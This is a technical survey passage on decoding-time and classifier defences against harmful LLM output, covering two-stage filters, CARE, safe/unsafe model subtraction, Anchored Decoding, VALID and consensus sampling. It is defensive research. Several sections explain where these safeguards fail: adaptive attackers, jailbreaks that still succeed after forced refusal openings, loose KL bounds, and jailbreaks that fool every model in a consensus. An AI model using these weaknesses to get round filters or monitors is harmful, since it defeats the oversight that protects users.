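*Constitutional Classifiers++* (January 2026) compares four systems, starting with the older design of separate input and output classifiers. The newest system begins with a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes the target model's internal state as input. A second stage combines a probe with an external classifier that classifies the request and reply together. This system was the most robust of the four and used the least compute. The paper describes its refusal rate in the first week of real use as acceptable.

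A two-stage filter saves money because most conversations are harmless. As an example with invented numbers, suppose the probe costs almost nothing and clears 95 per cent of traffic, and a full check adds 24 per cent to the cost of a reply. Running the full check on the other 5 per cent then adds only 1.2 per cent on average. A filter can therefore be cheaper than a safe and unsafe pair, which has to run for at least the start of every reply.

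Filters have also had a harder test than steering. Both filtering papers used people who tried to break the system, and the 2026 paper counts how many high-risk weaknesses they found per thousand queries. SafeDecoding's results come from a published collection of attack prompts, and SecDecoding's come mostly from 50 harmful requests. Nobody seems to have put filters and steering through the same test.

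### CARE: filter first, then steer

A filter can also determine when steering is needed. *CARE* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) holds back the latest 40 tokens of a reply from the user. A guard model, which is a classifier for harmful text, checks the reply after every 20 new tokens. If it flags the reply, the system deletes the 40 hidden tokens and rewrites them in a safer way, in at most five attempts.

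Hu and colleagues first tried steering every token without a guard. They subtracted the logits of an uncensored Qwen2.5-7B, given an unsafe system prompt, from those of the ordinary chat version:

$$z' = z - \alpha z^-$$

As $\alpha$ rose from 0 to 1, the share of harmful replies fell from 12.3 to 6.6 per cent, but the quality of replies that needed no steering fell from 64.5 to nearly 0. Quality was measured by how often GPT-4o chose the reply over one of its own.

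They conclude that steering everything does too much damage, but the result at $\alpha = 1$ is an extreme case. The weights 1 and −1 add up to zero, which breaks the condition that Dekoninck and colleagues give for model arithmetic. A word's score then depends only on the ratio of its probabilities under the two models, not on how likely the word is, so a bizarre word can get the highest score.

The guard made even this extreme setting usable. The table compares the results of different responses to an alarm on a set of safety test questions. The average wait includes the first 40 hidden tokens and another 40 for each new attempt.

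| Response to an alarm | Harmful replies (%) | Quality | Average wait (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the passage again normally | 10.1 | 58.3 | 66 |
| Guide each token with the guard's score | 6.6 | 56.2 | 61 |
| Subtract the unsafe model, $\alpha = 1$ | 4.6 | 49.6 | 58 |
| Subtract it for the rest of the reply, without further checks | 3.5 | 45.4 | 40 |
| Have the model criticise its answer | 4.5 | 56.0 | 57 |

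The first row is the most useful for comparing steering with repeated sampling. Up to five new attempts lowered the harmful share only from 12.3 to 10.1 per cent. Once a reply has started to go wrong, the model tends to repeat the mistake, as with the prompt for which 90 per cent of answers are toxic. Subtracting an unsafe model makes each attempt less likely to be harmful, so it removes more harm with fewer attempts.

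But self-criticism was a better use of the alarm than steering. In the last row, the system asks the model to reflect on what it has written and supplies an apology to begin the reflection. The self-criticism replaces the deleted passage, and the reply continues from there. This worked as well as subtraction and did less damage to quality. With only the opening apology, 6.1 per cent of replies were still harmful, and with only the instruction to reflect, 5.8 per cent were.

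Deleting more text at once also helped. The harmful share fell to about 1 per cent with longer hidden passages and a single new attempt, at an average wait of 120 tokens, but levelled off at around 4.5 per cent with short passages and up to 28 attempts. This is probably because a reply often takes a harmful turn well before the guard can recognise it, so a short deletion leaves the beginning of the problem in place. Quality declined somewhat in both cases.

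### Rewriting with a safe and an unsafe model

The same kind of pair can correct existing text. *Detoxifying Text with MaRCo* (2022) uses three versions of BART, a model trained to fill gaps in text: an ordinary one, a safe one trained on a million non-toxic comments, and an unsafe one trained on 100,000 toxic comments. The method masks the words where the safe and unsafe models differ most, then uses the models to replace them.

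In the sentence "Those idiots parked across the entrance again", the safe and unsafe models should make similar predictions for most of the words but very different ones for "idiots". MaRCo would mask that word and might replace it with "people". The divergence between the two models' predictions is enough to find the word to mask, but choosing a replacement also requires knowing which words the safe model prefers.

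BART uses the words on both sides of the gap, while a model steered from left to right uses only the words before it. BART can also fill one gap with several words or with none, so a replacement doesn't have to be the same length as the text it replaces. Khalatbari and colleagues describe a related method, ParaGeDi, which applies GeDi's arithmetic to a model that paraphrases the whole text.

Rewriting is the natural choice for text that a person wrote, or when the tone should change but the meaning should not. It does little against dangerous instructions in polite language, because they may contain no offensive word to mask, and replacing a few words would not turn them into a refusal. It also needs the finished text and enough memory for the helper models.

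### Choosing and combining methods

For an ordinary chat product, a trained filter is the best place to start. It can check a complete answer, including for harm that isn't apparent from any single word, and it works even when the developer can't see the model's probabilities. Re-ranking suits tasks where the user can wait and the model usually produces at least one good answer in a few tries. Steering is worth adding when the developer wants replies to appear immediately, or when attacks on the model succeed so often that a filter would have to catch nearly every unsafe reply.

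The methods also work together. In the 2021 experiment by Welbl and colleagues, the toxicity probability on toxic prompts was 0.76 with PPLM alone, 0.31 with repeated sampling alone, and 0.23 with both. PPLM steers by changing a model's internal state instead of contrasting a safe and an unsafe model, but both kinds of steering give the scorer better candidates.

Suppose an attack makes 90 per cent of replies harmful and steering reduces this to 10 per cent. If a filter misses a tenth of harmful replies, the user would receive a harmful reply in 1 per cent of attempts with steering, compared with 9 per cent without it. If the steered model could draw up to four replies, trying again whenever the filter blocked one, the harmful share would still be about 1 per cent, and the user would almost always get a reply.

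This multiplication works only if the filter and the safe model make different mistakes. If both were trained on the same labelled comments, the filter may miss the same harmful replies that steering misses, in which case it would add very little. A developer who combines them should train them on different data and measure how many harmful replies get past both.

Running the pair only after the guard raises an alarm, as CARE does, also saves time. If steering makes a reply take 3.6 times as long but only 1 per cent of replies need it, the average reply takes 2.6 per cent longer, plus the time the guard takes. This doesn't save memory, because the unsafe model has to stay loaded in case of an alarm.

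## Can any of these methods guarantee a safe output?

Subtracting an unsafe model guarantees nothing about the output, even when it works well in tests. A method can offer a guarantee if it limits how far the output may differ from a safe model's. But that guarantee is only as good as the safe model, and limits loose enough to keep the target model useful often rule out very little.

### Why subtraction guarantees nothing

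The subtraction formula depends on the ratio between the safe and unsafe models' probabilities, so a token can be generated even if the safe model gives it a very low probability. Suppose that, after a disguised request, the target model gives a probability of 0.9 to a token that begins a dangerous technical step. Neither small model has learned about the technique, and each gives that token a probability of 0.001, so the ratio is 1. If the two small models also give equal probabilities to every other token, the steered probability stays at 0.9 at any steering strength.

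Errors in tiny probabilities cause a different failure, because the ratio magnifies them. Suppose the safe model gives a harmful token a probability of 4 in a million and the unsafe model gives it 1 in a million. Nobody would notice this error in training, but a steering strength of 10, SecDecoding's maximum, multiplies the token's weight by about a million. Cutting the candidate list doesn't help if the target model already gives the token a high probability.

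Wang and colleagues acknowledge that SecDecoding depends on the small models recognising the harm. In preliminary tests, they gave three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters extra safety training. Even when a retrained model still answered a harmful request, refusal words had become more likely in its first five tokens. The contrast can therefore favour refusal even when the safe model itself fails, but nothing ensures that the effect is strong enough to prevent an unsafe answer.

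Complete control of the opening would not guarantee a safe output either. In another preliminary test, the same kinds of models had to begin with "I'm" when answering 100 jailbreak prompts found online. Between 19 and 40 per cent of the attacks still succeeded.

### Attackers who know the defence

SecDecoding's main tests use published types of attack, and those on the 72-billion-parameter model use prompts developed on a different model. None of these attacks targets the small steering models. An attacker who knew about the defence could use the same prompts or look for better ones, so the reported attack success rates are closer to a minimum than to a worst case.

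Keeping the decoding method secret is unlikely to help much. Wang and colleagues (a different team) cite research in their survey of decoding methods in which people with ordinary access to a model's online service cheaply worked out its decoding method and settings. They suggest that watermarking, which adds noise to the final probabilities, might make this harder. They also warn that attackers can exploit SafeDecoding and ROSE to produce harmful text. SecDecoding drew on earlier work that used small unsafe models to influence larger ones.

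A mathematical bound would be valuable here because it would also cover attacks that nobody has invented yet.

### Anchored Decoding: a limit on distance

*Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) limits the distance between the output and a safe model, with no unsafe model to subtract. It is designed to stop language models from reproducing copyrighted books. The safe model was trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text, while the more capable target model may have memorised copyrighted passages.

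At each token, the method looks for the distribution $\tilde P$ that is closest to the target model $P$ while staying within a budget $k$ of the safe model $P^+$:

$$\min_{\tilde P}\; D_{KL}(\tilde P \parallel P) \quad \text{subject to} \quad D_{KL}(\tilde P \parallel P^+) \le k$$

To solve this, put a price $\lambda$ on divergence from the safe model and minimise the sum of the two divergences, with the second multiplied by $\lambda$. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, the derivative of this sum has to be the same for every token $v$:

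$$\log\frac{\tilde P(v)}{P(v)} + \lambda \log\frac{\tilde P(v)}{P^+(v)} = \text{constant}$$

Solving for $\tilde P(v)$ gives a weighted geometric mean of the two models:

$$\tilde P(v) = \frac{1}{Z}\,P(v)^{\frac{1}{1+\lambda}}\,P^+(v)^{\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}}$$

If the target model is already within the budget, $\lambda$ is 0 and the method uses the target model unchanged. Otherwise, a short numerical search finds the $\lambda$ that uses the whole budget.

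This is the subtraction formula with the target model in place of the unsafe one and a strength of $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. The guarantee comes from choosing the strength separately at each token so that the distance never exceeds the budget.

Suppose the target model gives a memorised word a probability of 0.9 and an alternative 0.1, while the safe model gives them 0.1 and 0.9. With a budget of 0, the memorised word gets the safe model's probability of 0.1. Its probability rises to 0.5 with a budget of 0.51 nats and to 0.69 with 1 nat. At 1.76 nats or more, the budget has no effect and the word keeps the target model's probability of 0.9.

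### How the budgets add up

The probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the log-ratio for the text is the sum of the log-ratios for its tokens. Averaging over the texts that the method might write gives

$$D_{KL}(\tilde P_{\text{text}} \parallel P^+_{\text{text}}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t D_{KL}(\tilde P_t \parallel P^+_t)\right] \le \sum_t k_t$$

where $k_t$ is the budget for token $t$. A budget of 1.5 nats per token over 200 tokens therefore limits the divergence of the whole text to 300 nats. The bound is exact even though the method works token by token, but some other distribution over whole texts might make better use of the same 300 nats.

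He and colleagues let later tokens use the budget left over from earlier ones, which use little where the models agree. They also reduce the starting budget if the prompt looks memorised. To measure this, they average the log-ratios of the five prompt tokens that the target model favours most strongly over the safe model. If the prompt is the opening of a famous novel, the first words of the output may have to come from the safe model alone. Both rules keep the total within the original budget.

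### What the experiments found

The main experiment used Llama 3.1 70B as the target model and TinyComma, a 1.8-billion-parameter model that He and colleagues trained, as the safe one. When the models continued passages from 16 novels, the longest run of words copied verbatim averaged 10.7 words for Llama and 1.7 for TinyComma. The first two rows of the table use settings that closed at least 75 per cent of the gap between the models, averaged over six measures of copying. The last row uses 1.5 nats per token.

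| | Llama alone | Anchored Decoding | TinyComma alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims in biographies that were correct | 52% | 53% | 9% |
| Fluency, from 1 to 5 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Programming problems solved | 50.6% | 48.8% | 1.8% |

These results are strong, and generation took only about 1.1 times as long as with Llama alone. The best competing two-model method scored 44 per cent on biographies and 3.8 for fluency.

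But the programming result also shows how loose the limit is. TinyComma solves 1.8 per cent of the problems, while the combined system solves 48.8 per cent. A budget that allows such an increase could also allow an equally large increase in harmful output, if the target model tended to produce it. The method removed most of the copying in these tests, but the bound alone doesn't imply a reduction of that size.

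In one example, He and colleagues gave the system the opening of Donna Tartt's *The Goldfinch*. It wrote something new with 10 nats per token, but with 15 it continued with the novel's words, as Llama did alone.

### What a bound is worth

Suppose the safe model produces a bad output with a probability $q$ of one in a million. If the KL divergence is at most $K$, the combined system's probability $p$ of producing a bad output must satisfy

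$$p\log\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q} \le K$$

For a budget of 1 nat, the largest possible $p$ is about 9.5 per cent. A simpler estimate, $(K + \log 2)/\log(1/q)$, gives 12 per cent. A KL bound limits only an average, so a system can stay close to the safe model most of the time and use its whole budget on a rare, disastrous output.

A bound on the maximum ratio is much stricter. It means that no output, including a bad one, can be more than $e^K$ times as likely as under the safe model. With $K = 1$, a bad output that has a probability of one in a million under the safe model can have a probability of at most 2.7 in a million.

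| Budget for the whole text (nats) | Highest probability under a KL bound | Highest probability under a ratio bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 0.00011% |
| 1 | 9.5% | 0.00027% |
| 5 | 41% | 0.015% |
| 10 | 76% | 2.2% |
| 300 | 100% | 100% |

Both bounds become useless for such an event at about 13.8 nats, the natural logarithm of a million. Over 200 tokens, that is 0.07 nats per token, whereas He and colleagues used 1.5 per token in their tests of general usefulness.

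The bounds suit copyright better because a safe model's probability of producing a particular long passage is far below one in a million. If a safe model has never seen a 200-token passage and gives its tokens an average log-probability of −2, the whole passage has a probability of $e^{-400}$. A ratio bound of 300 nats then limits the chance of reproducing it to a negligible $e^{-100}$, although a KL bound of the same size still allows a chance of about 75 per cent. Harmful advice can be worded in countless ways, so its total probability may be much higher than that of any single wording.

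He and colleagues also describe a version of their method with a ratio bound. At each token it uses

$$\tilde P(v) = \min\bigl(c\,P(v),\; e^{k} P^+(v)\bigr)$$

where $c$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the example with the memorised word, a budget of 1 nat limits that word to 0.27, compared with 0.69 under the KL rule. This version offered a better trade-off between copying and fluency in their tests, but a worse one between copying and factual accuracy.

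### The price of staying close

A tight budget keeps the output close to that of the safe model, which is weaker. In the biography test, accuracy recovered quickly for well-known people as the budget grew, but more slowly for obscure ones. With both a memorised novel and a rare fact, the target model gives high probability to a word that the safe model gives low probability, and the KL divergence can't distinguish between the two cases. A better safe model reduces this loss of accuracy.

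The guarantee also depends on the safe model actually being safe, since the method inherits whatever risk that model has. He and colleagues point out that famous quotations can enter openly licensed text through blogs and forums, and that their bound is not a legal certificate. The problem is more serious for harmful requests, because the bound compares the two models' responses to the same prompt. If an attack makes the safe model comply 30 per cent of the time, a method that stays close to it may also comply often. He and colleagues suggest using the method for safety policies, but did not test it on harmful requests.

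### A bound that holds for every prompt

One way to deal with adversarial prompts is to keep the prompt away from the safe model. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, do this to keep specialised chatbots on topic. Their method, VALID, has a small guide model that has learned only from text on the permitted topic. The target model writes a complete answer $y$ of $N$ tokens to the prompt $x$, and VALID accepts it only if

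$$P(y \mid x) \le m^{N}\, G(y)$$

where $G(y)$ is the guide model's probability for the answer without the prompt, and $m$ is the ratio allowed per token. If $T$ attempts fail, VALID declines to answer. The probability of any particular answer is therefore at most $T m^N G(y)$, whatever the prompt. If $m$ is 2 and the guide gives an off-topic answer an average of 0.01 per token, the limit for 20 tokens and a single attempt is $0.02^{20}$, or about $10^{-34}$.

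Emde and colleagues tested VALID on medical questions, with Llama 3 8B as the target model and a guide with 184 million parameters. The score was 73.4 per cent without a limit on the probability of off-topic answers. It fell to 66.7 per cent when they required a limit of 1 in 100,000 for every off-topic answer in their test set, and to 47.7 per cent with a limit of 1 in 10 billion. The score fell because VALID rejected correct answers.

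The limit applies to each answer separately, so a million wordings of the same bad advice, each limited to 1 in 10 billion, could together have a probability of 1 in 10,000. The limit also ignores the prompt, so VALID might let a tax chatbot answer "once a year" when asked how often to shower, because that is a good answer to a question about tax returns. Emde and colleagues also expect that their small guide would often fail to distinguish similar sentences with opposite meanings. VALID can probably stop a medical chatbot from discussing tax fraud, but it is much less suited to stopping dangerous medical advice.

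### Agreement between several models

Anchored Decoding and VALID both require the developer to know which model is safe. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, need only assume that at least $s$ of $n$ models are safe. Their algorithm picks one model at random and lets it write a complete output $y$. It then accepts the output with probability

$$\frac{\text{average of the } s \text{ lowest probabilities that the models give } y}{\text{average of all } n \text{ probabilities}}$$

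After $R$ failed attempts, it gives no answer.

Suppose two of three models are safe. If the models assign probabilities of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.9 to an output, the algorithm accepts it with probability 0.015/0.31, or about 5 per cent. If all three assign it the same probability, the algorithm always accepts it. An unsafe model can therefore do little to promote an output that is unlikely under the other two.

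Kalai and colleagues prove that the risk of an unsafe output is at most $R$ times the average risk of the $s$ safest models. This holds for any definition of "unsafe", including harms that nobody can detect by inspecting the output, such as a message hidden in an image. They tested consensus sampling with three image sources, one of which always hid a credit card number. Picking a source at random would produce a hidden number a third of the time, but consensus sampling never did across 30 prompts. The share of prompts without an answer fell from 37 per cent with one attempt to zero with four. The test was small, and it was easy because the unsafe source gave its own image a probability of 1 and the ordinary sources' images a probability of 0.

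The drawback is that the algorithm sometimes gives no answer. If the two safe models overlap by 0.2 (half the sum of the absolute differences between their output probabilities is 0.8), the chance of no answer after $R$ attempts is at most $0.9^R$. With 20 attempts, this limit is 12 per cent, and the risk is at most 20 times that of the safe models. But two language models may overlap very little on long answers because they phrase things differently, and the algorithm would then almost never answer. It is better suited to short, tightly specified outputs such as a yes or no.

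*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) changes the algorithm so that it refuses less often. When every attempt has failed, the new version tosses a coin to decide whether to refuse or return one of the rejected outputs. If only one attempt is allowed, the original bound no longer holds, because the algorithm may return an unsafe output that the test has just rejected.

Kalai and colleagues expect consensus sampling to work better against backdoors (hidden triggers planted in a model) than against jailbreaks. An attacker would have to plant the same backdoor in more than $n - s$ of the models, but a single jailbreak often works on many models. If it works on all of them, they all give the same harmful answer and the algorithm accepts it.
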